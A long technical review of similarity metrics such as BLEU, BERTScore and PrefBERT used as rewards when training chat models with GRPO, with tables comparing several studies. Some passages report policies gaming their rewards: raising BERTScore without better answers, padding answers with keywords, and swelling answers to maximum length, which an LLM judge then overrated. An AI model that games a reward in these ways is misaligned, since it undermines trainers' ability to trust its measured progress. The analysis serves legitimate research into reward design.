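The policy samples a mixture, "The museum opens at nine and closes at four". The table applies all three methods to unsmoothed BLEU.

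| Answer | Pooled n-grams | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of reference 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Copy of reference 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mixture | 1 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

Pooling gives the mixture a perfect score even though neither reference lists those hours, because every run of up to four words in it occurs in at least one of the references. The mean ranks the mixture first, for the same reason it favoured the blended travel advice in the previous section. Only the maximum ranks both copies above the mixture.

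Averaging over more references can also lower the scores. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) reports this drop for two datasets whose references varied widely, but not for a third whose references were nearly alike. Such a drop has no effect on GRPO when it is the same for every answer to a prompt.

Five references from language models probably cover a narrower range of good answers than five from people. *References Matter* found that summaries by different models varied much less than summaries by different people, especially in meaning and sentence structure.

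*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises using BLEU only with several diverse references and for tasks where good answers are similar to each other. Chatbot prompts with a single reference meet neither condition, which makes the results of Chang and colleagues surprising.

### Agreement with human choices

Before any training, Chang and colleagues tested whether similarity to a reference predicts which answers people prefer. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and pick the better of two answers from unnamed models. They excluded ties and very short or long texts, then sampled 900 pairs. Nine language models wrote the references, and the researchers kept the 889 prompts that all nine had answered. They took the answer with the higher similarity score as the metric's prediction.

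| Scorer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

Both reward-model figures come from the paper's description of the experiment. The introduction gives a lower figure for the larger model, 75.6%, and Chang and colleagues left both numbers in the final NeurIPS 2025 version. The higher figure is the safer choice because it appears with the other results and is less favorable to BLEU.

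With 889 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so BLEU with five references clearly beats the length rule, but its gap to the smaller reward model could be due to chance. ROUGE-L and BERTScore, with a single reference from Claude, agreed with users about as often as BLEU did. High agreement therefore seems to depend more on having a strong reference than on the choice of metric. This makes sense because a similarity metric can compare a figure with the one in the reference, while a reward model has to rely on what it learned in training. Averaging BLEU with a reward model gave higher agreement than either alone, so the two must make partly different mistakes.

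Agreement rose as Chang and colleagues added references, but the models that wrote the references also changed. The two-reference set came from Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, and only the set of four included a reference from Claude. Some of the rise may be due to Claude's better references rather than to their number, since one strong reference already gave over 72% agreement.

In a larger sample of 18,219 pairs, using Claude's references, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning.

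Other comparisons are less favourable to similarity. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used an OpenAI embedding model to score each answer by its similarity to a reference. This method identified the preferred answer 66% of the time on harmlessness, 63% on standard language tasks and 64% on multilingual prompts. A 27-billion-parameter reward model reached 76%, 71% and 77% without the reference. Li, Chang and colleagues cite several earlier papers for the view that reference-based metrics correlate poorly with human preferences on long answers.

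The quality of the answers may explain part of the disagreement. The Chatbot Arena answers came from 2023 models, and many contained plain errors that a 2025 reference would expose. In *References Matter*, metrics agreed less with human ratings on summaries by recent language models than on summaries by older systems. Extra references improved agreement for the older systems but not for the recent models.

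### Length of the reference

The length of the references had a large effect on BLEU's agreement with users. Gemini's references were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers being judged, and Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between this difference in length and BLEU's agreement with users. They suspect that longer texts contain more unmatched n-grams, which obscure the useful signal.

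BLEU's brevity penalty offers a more direct explanation. Take two answers of 100 and 120 tokens, and suppose their n-gram precision is the same:

| Length of the reference | Penalty factor, 100 tokens | Penalty factor, 120 tokens | Advantage of the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 tokens (1.6 times the shorter answer) | 0.55 | 0.72 | 31% |
| 450 tokens (4.5 times the shorter answer) | 0.030 | 0.064 | 112% |

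With the 450-token reference, the longer answer scores more than twice as high just because it is 20% longer. A shorter answer would have to match the reference's wording far more closely to score higher, so BLEU behaves almost like a rule that always picks the longer answer. That rule agreed with users only 65.1% of the time.

### Training with different references

To test how much the references matter, Chang and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, with BLEU as the reward and varied the source of the references. Each run used 1,000 prompts on which the base model had scored low. The scores below are averages over four chatbot benchmarks graded by an LLM judge.

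| References | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 45.3 |
| Tulu 3, o4-mini, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |
| Base model, no training | 34.3 |

Gemini's references produced almost no gain on average. The score rose from 51.8 to 61.8 on the WildBench benchmark but fell from 16.2 to 10.1 on the first version of ArenaHard. Length is again a likely cause. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512 during training. For a reference of that length, the brevity penalty multiplies the score of a 200-token answer by 0.10 and that of a 512-token answer by 0.73. The reward is therefore much higher for answers that fill the limit, even if they break off mid-sentence. The Tulu 3 references did not have this problem, because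 the researchers had removed any answer longer than 512 tokens.

Apart from Gemini's, the model-written references gave similar results. References from Llama did about as well as those from Claude and DeepSeek-V3, which are far stronger models. Differences of a point or two mean little here. When Chang and colleagues used 5,000 prompts instead of 1,000, the score with Tulu 3 references fell from 45.3 to 44.6, while the score from training on a reward model rose from 44.1 to 45.9. So it is unclear whether Tulu 3's partly human-written references were better than the rest.

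The researchers then compared each author's agreement score with the result of training on that author's references, and found a correlation of 0.34. They call this moderately strong, but it rests on only five models. Five unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least that far from zero more than half the time. The Llama version named in the paper also differs slightly between the two experiments.

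Shi and colleagues found that the effect of using references from a weaker model depended on the benchmark. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the references, then trained it with DPO on pairs chosen by an LLM judge that had access to the references. Replacing DeepSeek-V3's references with GPT-4o mini's lowered the final AlpacaEval score from 73.1 to 44.4, but the Arena-Hard score only from 58.7 to 58.3. Most of the AlpacaEval gap was already present before DPO, when the model scored 53.9 with DeepSeek-V3's references and 28.7 with GPT-4o mini's.

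A reference can also be too good for the policy. In *Writing-RL* (2025), an LLM judge rewarded answers that compared well with a reference. References written by the policy itself soon became too easy to beat, while the best available references were so hard to beat that early training became unstable. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) makes a related point that, for reasoning problems, a solution very unlike the model's own attempts can be a poor target for direct training. A similarity reward is less prone to the problem of references that are too hard to beat, because it gives every answer partial credit. But if all of a policy's answers are far from the reference, the differences between their scores may mostly reflect chance matches.

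### Why agreement does not guarantee a good training signal

The agreement study used Chatbot Arena pairs, each from two models that often differed widely in quality. The training runs used GRPO, which compares several answers from one policy. These answers tend to share the same knowledge and style, so the metric has to detect smaller differences. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when the benchmark's prompts or answers differ substantially from those in training.

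They also prove that accuracy would not be enough even on the right answers. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while the gradient depends on the size of the gap. If a reward gives similar scores to all the answers that the policy is likely to write, training is slow. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$\big(\text{average variance of the reward across the policy's answers}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

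If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound rises by a factor of 10. A reward that ranks every pair correctly can therefore lead to slower improvement than a much less accurate one. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward that works well for one model may work badly for another. Razin and colleagues report that these conclusions held in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. GRPO's division by the standard deviation should offset part of the slowdown but also increase noise.

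Agreement rates also don't show what kind of mistakes a metric makes. Suppose two metrics each agree with people 74% of the time. One metric's mistakes are random and largely cancel out over thousands of prompts. The other makes most of its mistakes by scoring longer answers too highly, so training steadily lengthens the policy's output.

Research on reward models suggests that agreement is only a rough guide. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used reward models of varying accuracy to train policies with PPO. Reward models with very low scores on its benchmark produced weak policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy when they were built from a different starting model than the policy was. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that few papers show that their reward caused the improvement they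 report. It calls for comparison with a run that uses random rewards, like those in the previous section, and a run that uses known correct answers, as a ceiling.

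## Training chat models on similarity alone: three studies that disagree

Three studies have used GRPO to train chat models on a similarity score with no other reward, and they reach different conclusions. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU did nearly as well as a reward model. Li, Chang and colleagues found that ROUGE-L and BERTScore made small chat models worse, and proposed a trained scorer called PrefBERT instead. Jiang and colleagues found that BLEU did worse than every alternative they tried except random numbers. The first two studies share an author, Yapei Chang, but all three differ in almost every detail of their set-up:

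| | Chang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | base | instruct | base, plus one instruct model |
| Similarity rewards | BLEU, BERTScore | ROUGE-L, BERTScore | BLEU |
| Training prompts | 5,000 with the lowest BLEU scores | 29,536 from three datasets | 10,000 chosen at random |
| References | Tulu 3, partly human-written | Reddit users, an older OpenAI model, web documents | GPT-4o mini |
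| Samples per prompt | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Longest answer in training | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| LLM judge | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4, which also sees the reference | GPT-4.1 mini |

### BLEU on base models

Chang and colleagues used BLEU to score the answers that Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, gave to about 50,000 prompts. They then trained the model with GRPO for one pass over the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores. An LLM judge graded the trained model on four benchmarks: MT-Bench, with 80 multi-turn questions; two versions of ArenaHard, each with 500 difficult requests; and WildBench, with 1,024 requests from real users.

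Jiang and colleagues later trained the same two Qwen models with the same reward, as a baseline for their own method. The table gives the average benchmark scores from both studies.

| Training signal | Chang, 7B | Chang, 3B | Jiang, 7B | Jiang, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| Random numbers | 35.3 | 25.8 | 12.6 | 11.0 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 31.6 | 23.8 |
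| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | – | – |
| SFT, several passes | 45.8 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 26.7 |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 45.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 | 28.8 |
| Alibaba's own instruct model | 51.2 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 29.3 |

Scores from the two studies are not directly comparable. Jiang's average covers five benchmarks, including IFEval, which uses a program to check constraints such as "do not use commas". Jiang's average also includes MT-Bench scores out of 10, while Chang's converts them to scores out of 100.

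The runs with random rewards show that BLEU carried real information. Random rewards raised three of the four averages by about a point and lowered the fourth by 4.3, while BLEU raised all four by between 3.7 and 20 points. In Chang's 7B experiment, the reward model's lead over BLEU came almost entirely from MT-Bench, where the policy trained with the reward model scored 76.8 and the one trained with BLEU scored 70.8. On each of the other three benchmarks, the two policies were within 0.6 points.

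BLEU looks less impressive next to supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same references and needs no sampling. Fine-tuning's score of 40.0 comes from a single pass through the 5,000 references, which takes far fewer updates than GRPO's 1,250. When Chang and colleagues continued fine-tuning to 1,250 updates, it beat BLEU on all four benchmarks for both Qwen models. They say that no comparison of the two methods is strictly fair. But using equal numbers of updates probably favours GRPO, if anything, because the policy must also write 32 answers for each GRPO update.

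The third model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, was too weak to start from directly, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on all 50,000 references. Training with BLEU as the reward then raised its average score from 29.1 to 32.2, and training with the reward model raised it to 31.6. Another pass of supervised fine-tuning reached 33.2, and 1,250 updates reached 32.1.

The two studies' results therefore agree more than their conclusions do. In both, training with BLEU as the reward greatly improved a 7-billion-parameter base model but did not match several passes of supervised fine-tuning. At that size, BLEU achieved 89% of the reward model's gain in Chang's experiment and 78% in Jiang's. At 3 billion parameters, Jiang's figure was higher, at 74% compared with 61% in Chang's.

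### Hard prompts and easy prompts

The result depended heavily on which prompts Chang and colleagues chose. They trained the 7B model on four sets of 1,000 prompts, sorted by how well the base model's answers had scored on BLEU:

| Training prompts | Average after training |
|---|---|
| Lowest BLEU | 45.3 |
| Random | 40.7 |
| Middling BLEU | 38.8 |
| Highest BLEU | 33.4 |

Training on the highest-scoring prompts left the model scoring slightly below the base model's 34.3. One likely reason is that when the model already answers a prompt much as the reference does, its samples differ mainly in wording, but GRPO still makes a full-sized update. A very low BLEU score, by contrast, often means the base model has not answered at all. Asked for four headlines about a discovery in bio-energy, it wrote a programming exercise about baskets of fruit, with some Korean mixed in. If even one of eight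 samples contains headlines, BLEU can easily pick it out.

The reward model seemed to depend less on the choice of prompts. When trained with it on the 5,000 prompts it scored lowest, the 7B policy averaged 45.8, compared with 45.9 on the prompts chosen by BLEU. But Llama dropped from 31.6 on BLEU's prompts to 27.8 on the reward model's, below its starting point. Both sets contain hard prompts, so without a reward-model run on random prompts, it is unclear how much of BLEU's near-parity with the reward model comes from selecting hard prompts.

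### BERTScore and other rewards in the same set-up

Chang and colleagues also tried BERTScore on the 1,000 hardest prompts, with five references for each. The policy averaged 44.2, the same as with BLEU and those references. This is a good result for BERTScore, because the researchers had chosen the prompts for their low BLEU scores. Training on the harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE-L gave an average of 41.6.

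Adding BLEU to the reward model's score gave 43.9, compared with 45.3 for BLEU alone and 44.1 for the reward model alone. The combination did not produce a better policy here, even though it had agreed with human choices more often than either part. Requiring the policy to write out its reasoning before each answer lowered the BLEU result from 45.3 to 38.6.

### Facts and human opinion

A policy could raise its BLEU score by copying common phrases without becoming more useful. To check for this, Chang and colleagues measured factual accuracy with VeriScore, a program that extracts the checkable claims from an answer and searches the web for support for each one. Its score combines precision, the share of claims that have support, with recall, which reaches its maximum once the answer contains a set number of supported claims.

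| Question set | SFT | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, short questions on current facts | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact, long factual answers | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians, history questions from Reddit | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained policy also had the highest precision on all three sets. On FreshQA, 63.9% of its claims were supported, compared with 56.0% for the policy trained with the reward model, which wrote nearly twice as much.

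However, VeriScore does not check whether an answer is right. When asked for the age of the oldest living person, all three policies named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022, and each gave a different wrong date of birth. The BLEU-trained policy added that Tanaka had lived through both world wars and the Great Depression. These claims counted as supported and raised the score, although the claim about the Great Depression was listed twice and the program rejected it the second time.

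Two of the paper's authors then compared the BLEU and reward-model policies on 120 prompts, without knowing which policy had produced each answer. The first judged the BLEU answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the second in 52.5%. The second annotator preferred the reward model's answer in the other 47.5%, and preferred the BLEU answer less often than that unless ties made up under 5% of the verdicts. The two annotators agreed only modestly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison supports the claim that the policies are of similar quality, but it could not detect a small difference.

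Using a single reference did not seem to harm creative writing either. On WildBench's creative tasks, the 7B policy scored 66.7 when trained with BLEU and 67.2 when trained with the reward model, up from 51.3 for the base model.

### PrefBERT, a scorer trained on ratings

Li and colleagues still scored answers against a reference, but they replaced the fixed similarity formula with a trained model, PrefBERT, which is a ModernBERT encoder with 150 million parameters. They trained it on about 19,000 examples, each with a reference, an answer, and a rating from 1 to 5 of the answer's quality against the reference. The examples came from two existing collections, one mostly of long answers rated on qualities such as emotional intelligence and the other of answers rated for correctness.

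The encoder reads the reference $z$ and the answer $y$ together as one string and produces a single vector $\mathbf{h}(z,y)$. A final layer turns this vector into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\hat r = \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}(z,y) + b\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned weights. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat r$ and the rating $s$ rescaled to $(s-1)/4$, so a rating of 4 becomes a target of 0.75.

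Unlike BERTScore, PrefBERT can learn which differences from the reference matter and can reward qualities the reference lacks. But it isn't given the prompt, so it can detect that an answer has ignored an instruction only if the reference makes this apparent.

The policies were Qwen2.5 instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The training prompts came from ELI5, which has Reddit questions with answers from other users; Alpaca, which has answers by OpenAI's text-davinci-003; and LongForm, which pairs web documents and other human-written texts with instructions that a language model wrote to fit them. GPT-4 rated the policies' answers from 1 to 5 against the references. Four of the authors also rated the 3B policies' answers to 150 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer.

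| Training signal | GPT-4's rating, 1.5B | GPT-4's rating, 3B | Human rating, 3B | Words per answer, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruct model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model, 3 billion parameters | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| SFT on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

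Training on BERTScore badly damaged the smaller model but had little effect on the larger one, which human raters judged no better or worse than before training. The average BERTScore rose by 0.25 during the 3B run. That is a large rise, because raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, though Li and colleagues interpret it as a sign of limited learning. The policy evidently learned to raise its reward without writing better answers.

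The results for the reward model show how misleading an LLM judge can be. By step 60 of training, the policy trained with it was writing answers of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 rated this policy marginally above PrefBERT's, although its instructions called for concise answers. The human raters disliked the long answers and rated the policy well below the model it started from.

Human raters scored the policy trained with PrefBERT highest of the trained policies, though its lead over the starting model is modest for 150 prompts. The published figures also contain an error, since PrefBERT's overall average human rating is given as 3.36, which is lower than its average on each of the three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5).

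Some of PrefBERT's advantage may come from presentation. The policy trained with it used headings, lists or other formatting in 81% of answers, up from 29% before training. In one of the paper's examples of good instruction-following, the question is who Jagadeesh Kanna is. The reference describes a film actor, but the policy's answer describes the founder of an online furniture company. The accompanying analysis praises the answer's depth without mentioning the contradiction.

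### Keywords and style checks

Jiang and colleagues argue that BLEU spends most of its credit on words that don't matter. Their keyword-and-style method, mentioned earlier, is called RLVRR. Before training, GPT-4o mini prepares each prompt in three steps:

1. It lists the key points that an answer must cover.
2. For each point, it picks keywords of one or two words from the reference. Together they make up about 15% of the text.
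3. It writes three to six short Python functions that check features of the reference's style, such as its length, headings and number of paragraphs, and gives each a weight.

During training, a program finds the keywords in each sampled answer, keeping their order and any repeats. If $K_z^m$ and $K_y^m$ are the lists of keywords for point $m$ in the reference and the answer, the content reward is

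$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)}{\max\big(|K_z^m|,\, |K_y^m|\big)},$$

where LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence and $M$ is the number of key points. With several references, each point takes its best match. The final reward is the average of $r_c$ and the weighted share of style checks that the answer passes.

Suppose a user asks whether Facebook changed its name. The reference has two key points, with the keywords "Meta Platforms" for the new name and "October 2021" for the date. An answer that gives only the date scores 0 on the first point and 1 on the second, so its content reward is 0.5. If it gives the date twice, its score on the second point falls to 1/2 and the reward to 0.25. Keyword matching does not detect negation, so "Facebook did not become Meta Platforms in October 2021" earns full marks for content.

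In the paper's sample answers to this question, which comes from one of the benchmarks, the policies trained on BLEU and on the reward model both answered that Facebook had not changed its name, while those trained with RLVRR and with supervised fine-tuning answered correctly.

RLVRR averaged 39.8 on the 7B base model, compared with 31.6 for BLEU and 37.3 for the reward model. Supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 references reached 38.5. RLVRR used only 10,000 prompts, with three references for each. Preparing the extra references, keywords and style checks cost an estimated $21.

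To find out which parts of the method mattered, Jiang and colleagues changed them one at a time on the 3B model:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 31.1 |
| One reference instead of three | 30.7 |
| No style checks | 28.3 |
| Keywords chosen by word frequency (TF-IDF) | 27.4 |
| Keywords chosen at random | 27.0 |
| BLEU, for comparison | 23.8 |
| No keywords, only style checks | 18.1 |
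| Share of keywords present, ignoring order and repeats | 17.8 |

The last row is the variant, described earlier, whose policy padded its answers with keywords.

Keywords without style checks beat BLEU by 4.5 points and came within half a point of the reward model's 28.8. This supports the argument that BLEU counts too many unimportant words. But even randomly chosen keywords, combined with style checks, beat BLEU by 3.2 points, so a language model's careful selection of keywords explains only part of the improvement.

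The researchers also compared the RLVRR model with a supervised fine-tuned model by testing both on 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 new ones. Average embedding similarity to the reference fell from 0.85 on the training prompts to 0.76 on the new ones for the fine-tuned model, and from 0.84 to 0.78 for the RLVRR model. The fine-tuned model therefore seems to have memorised somewhat more of its references.

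### Rewards from probabilities and rubrics

A reference can also guide training without any comparison of its words with the policy's. RLPR, one of the baselines in Jiang's study, uses the probability that the policy itself assigns to the reference. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains, the policy first writes some reasoning $c$. The program then averages the probabilities of the reference's tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$ given that reasoning, and subtracts the score that the reference gets without it:

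$$r = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, c, z_{<t}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})\right)$$

Here $z_{<t}$ is the sequence of reference tokens before position $t$, and clipping limits the result. The reasoning earns a reward if it makes the reference more predictable.

A related method, VeriFree, uses the probability of the whole reference. This works for short answers but becomes impractical for long ones. If the policy gives each token a probability of 0.9, a 10-token reference has a probability of 0.35, and a 200-token reference less than one in a billion. Averaging over tokens avoids this problem, but Jiang and colleagues note that earlier experiments with both methods used answers of only about ten words.

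Another baseline used rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. GPT-4o mini judged whether each sampled answer met them. This method can give an answer credit for meeting the rubric however it is worded, but it requires a language model to read every answer during training.

| Training signal | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 9.6 | 40.9 |
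| BLEU | 31.6 | 23.8 | 39.4 |
| SFT, 10,000 references | 36.3 | 26.7 | 43.1 |
| Reference probability (RLPR) | 36.7 | 27.5 | 43.3 |
| Rubrics | 37.2 | 28.3 | 43.5 |
| Reward model | 37.3 | 28.8 | 44.3 |
| RLVRR | 39.8 | 31.1 | 46.3 |

On the 7B model, supervised fine-tuning, probabilities, rubrics and the reward model all scored within a point of each other, while BLEU scored about five points lower. Three of the four methods that did better also relied on references or checklists, so BLEU's poor result in this experiment seems to come from the metric itself rather than from the use of references.

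### Base models gain and instruct models lose

The clearest pattern across the three studies is that results varied with the starting model. In the main experiments, according to the LLM judges, training with BLEU improved all five models that had not yet been through their developer's instruction training. All five similarity runs on instruct models lowered the average score: ROUGE-L and BERTScore on each of two Qwen models, and BLEU on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

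This makes sense, because a base model has to learn to answer the question, stay on the subject and stop, and almost any good reference shows how to do this. An instruct model already does these things, so it can only improve in finer ways that the metrics measure poorly, and a noisy reward can do it more harm. In Jiang's study, random rewards reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 40.9 to 12.7 but barely changed the Qwen base models.

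The losses on the Llama instruct model were also uneven. Training on BLEU raised its Arena-Hard score from 34.3 to 39.6 but lowered its scores on two tests of detailed constraints, IFEval (from 76.8 to 69.2) and FollowBench (from 54.2 to 49.8). Chang and colleagues used neither of those two tests, and on Arena-Hard alone, BLEU would have looked like a success with this model too.

However, the starting model is confounded with other differences between the studies. Li and colleagues trained no base models. Jiang and colleagues used BLEU as the reward for Qwen base models and a Llama instruct model, but not for the base and instruct versions of the same model. Training Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version on the same prompts and references would isolate the effect of the starting model.

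### References

Poor references probably explain much of the damage in Li's study. Supervised fine-tuning on them lowered the 3B model's rating by one point, so a policy that imitated them well would have been worse than the model it started from. In one sample, the fine-tuned model answers a question about the Big Bang by saying twice that we don't know.

Training with BERTScore hurt the smaller model most on ELI5, whose references are casual Reddit answers. The model's rating fell by 1.27 on ELI5, but by only about 0.4 on each of the other two datasets. The 3B model's rating fell by about 0.1 on all three. PrefBERT used the same references and improved both models, which shows that a scorer can get useful information from references that are not worth copying.

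Jiang's results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct need a different explanation. Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o mini's references raised the average from 40.9 to 43.1, so the references were good enough to improve the model. Training with BLEU as the reward, using references from the same source, lowered the average to 39.4. This is the strongest evidence in the three studies against BLEU as a reward.

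### Prompts, comparison methods and evaluation

Prompt selection may explain most of the difference between Chang's and Jiang's results on the 7B base model. With random prompts, Chang's BLEU policy averaged 40.7, 5.2 points below the main reward-model run. Jiang's BLEU policy, also trained on random prompts, scored 5.7 points below the reward-model policy. The similar gaps could be a coincidence, since Chang's random run used only 1,000 prompts and the benchmarks differ. But they suggest that BLEU needs prompts on which the starting model fails badly.

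The strength of the competing methods matters as well. Both studies used the first version of ArenaHard with the same judge and the same GPT-4 answers as the standard of comparison:

| Qwen2.5-7B on ArenaHard | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.2 | 8.9 |
| BLEU | 29.3 | 44.1 |
| SFT, several passes | 31.4 | 53.2 |
| Reward model | 29.8 | 53.5 |

BLEU scored much higher in the study that rejected it, but the other methods' scores rose even more. Jiang's reward model was a newer version from the same developer, which could have widened the gap. The newer reward model cannot explain why supervised fine-tuning also scored higher, which suggests that the prompts and references were better too. Longer answers in training may also have helped.

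Both studies drew eight samples per prompt, so group size cannot explain their disagreement. Li and colleagues drew four, which makes the group average less reliable. That may have hurt a noisy metric such as BERTScore more than the others, but training with either PrefBERT or the reward model still raised GPT-4's ratings with groups of four.

Chang's and Jiang's studies also used the same judge. Li's judge was given the reference, which should have helped policies trained to produce similar text, so the judge is unlikely to explain BERTScore's poor ratings. The choice of judge matters more for the reward-model results, because GPT-4 and human raters disagreed sharply about the 710-word answers. Jiang and colleagues report no human ratings, though one of their five benchmarks corrects for length.

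### Later tests

*RLSR* (2025) tests sentence embeddings in place of BLEU. The reward is the similarity between the embeddings of the sampled answer and the reference. The paper applies this reward on two datasets of 100,000 examples each and reports better instruction-following than supervised fine-tuning. The policy also receives a penalty of −1 if it repeats a passage longer than 100 characters and more than a tenth of the reference's length, presumably because embedding similarity alone does too little to discourage repetition.

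*Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about spoken recordings. Using BLEU, ROUGE or METEOR as the reward generally gave the best score on that same metric, and training on BLEU gave the highest average across all the metrics. These metrics all measure similarity to the reference, so the comparison can't show which answers a listener would prefer.

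Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, evaluated the BLEU-trained models that Chang and colleagues released. They compared these models mainly with policies that reason before answering, but also trained Qwen2.5-7B without reasoning, apparently with the same reward model that Chang's study used. WildBench scores here run from −100 to 100, where 0 means the answers are as good as GPT-4's.

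| Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard v2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −65.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 39.1 |
| BLEU | −6.5 | 29.5 | 12.8 | 42.8 |
| Reward model, no reasoning | 13.4 | 48.4 | 8.8 | 50.7 |

BLEU again greatly improved on the base model, and it led on ArenaHard v2. The reward model was well ahead on the other three benchmarks. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute their own policies' advantage to the reward model, but they also trained on different prompts, about 7,500 requests from real users.

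*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) kept the reward model fixed and changed only the training prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 score was 34.3 after training on mathematics, 47.8 on questions from many fields and 61.2 on chat requests. Because prompts alone can change the score this much, the 19-point gap between BLEU and the reward model on that benchmark could come from the reward, the prompts or both.

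## Combining similarity with correctness, format and other objectives

Many trainers combine similarity with other signals, such as whether an answer is correct, in the right language or in the requested format. The table lists four ways to do this. In the table, $s$ is an answer's similarity to the reference, and $c$ is 1 if the answer passes another check and 0 if it fails. $L_{\text{sim}}$ is the reinforcement learning loss for the similarity reward, and $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised fine-tuning loss. The trainer chooses $\gamma$, the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$, and the threshold $\tau$.

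| Method | Formula |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of losses | $L = \gamma L_{\text{sim}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{SFT}}$ |
| Weighted sum of rewards | $r = w_c\, c + w_s\, s$ |
| Gate | $r = c\,(w_c + w_s\, s)$ |
| Threshold | $r = 1$ if $s > \tau$, otherwise $-1$ |

### Mixing similarity with next-word prediction

In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues divided each training text between the two losses. They first trained a small recurrent network to predict the reference's next word. They then kept that loss for all but the last two or three words, let the network write the ending itself, and trained it on the ending using REINFORCE with BLEU or ROUGE-2 as the reward. Every few passes through the data, they moved the boundary back by another two or three words, until the network was writing the whole text.

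| Task and metric | Next-word prediction only | Gradual mixture |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 16.22 |
| German-to-English translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.73 |
| Image captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 29.16 |

These networks needed the gradual schedule. REINFORCE alone never converged in a reasonable time, and using both losses without the schedule also failed. But each gain in the table is on the metric used as the reward, and nobody rated the texts. On headlines, training on ROUGE-2, which here measured only recall, lowered BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80.

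*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained a summariser on news articles with the weighted sum of losses in the first row of the opening table, using ROUGE-L as the reward and $\gamma = 0.9984$. For 100 articles, five people each scored the summaries from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
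|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction only | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The policy with the highest ROUGE-L wrote by far the least readable summaries, which often broke into fragments towards the end. One summary of a motor race finished with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. .", yet its ROUGE-1 score was 50, compared with 44 for the mixed model's summary of the same article. The mixed model's summary was readable but wrongly described the driver Jenson Button as a rival's team-mate. Next-word prediction had restored fluency, which ROUGE does not measure, but neither loss measures factual accuracy.

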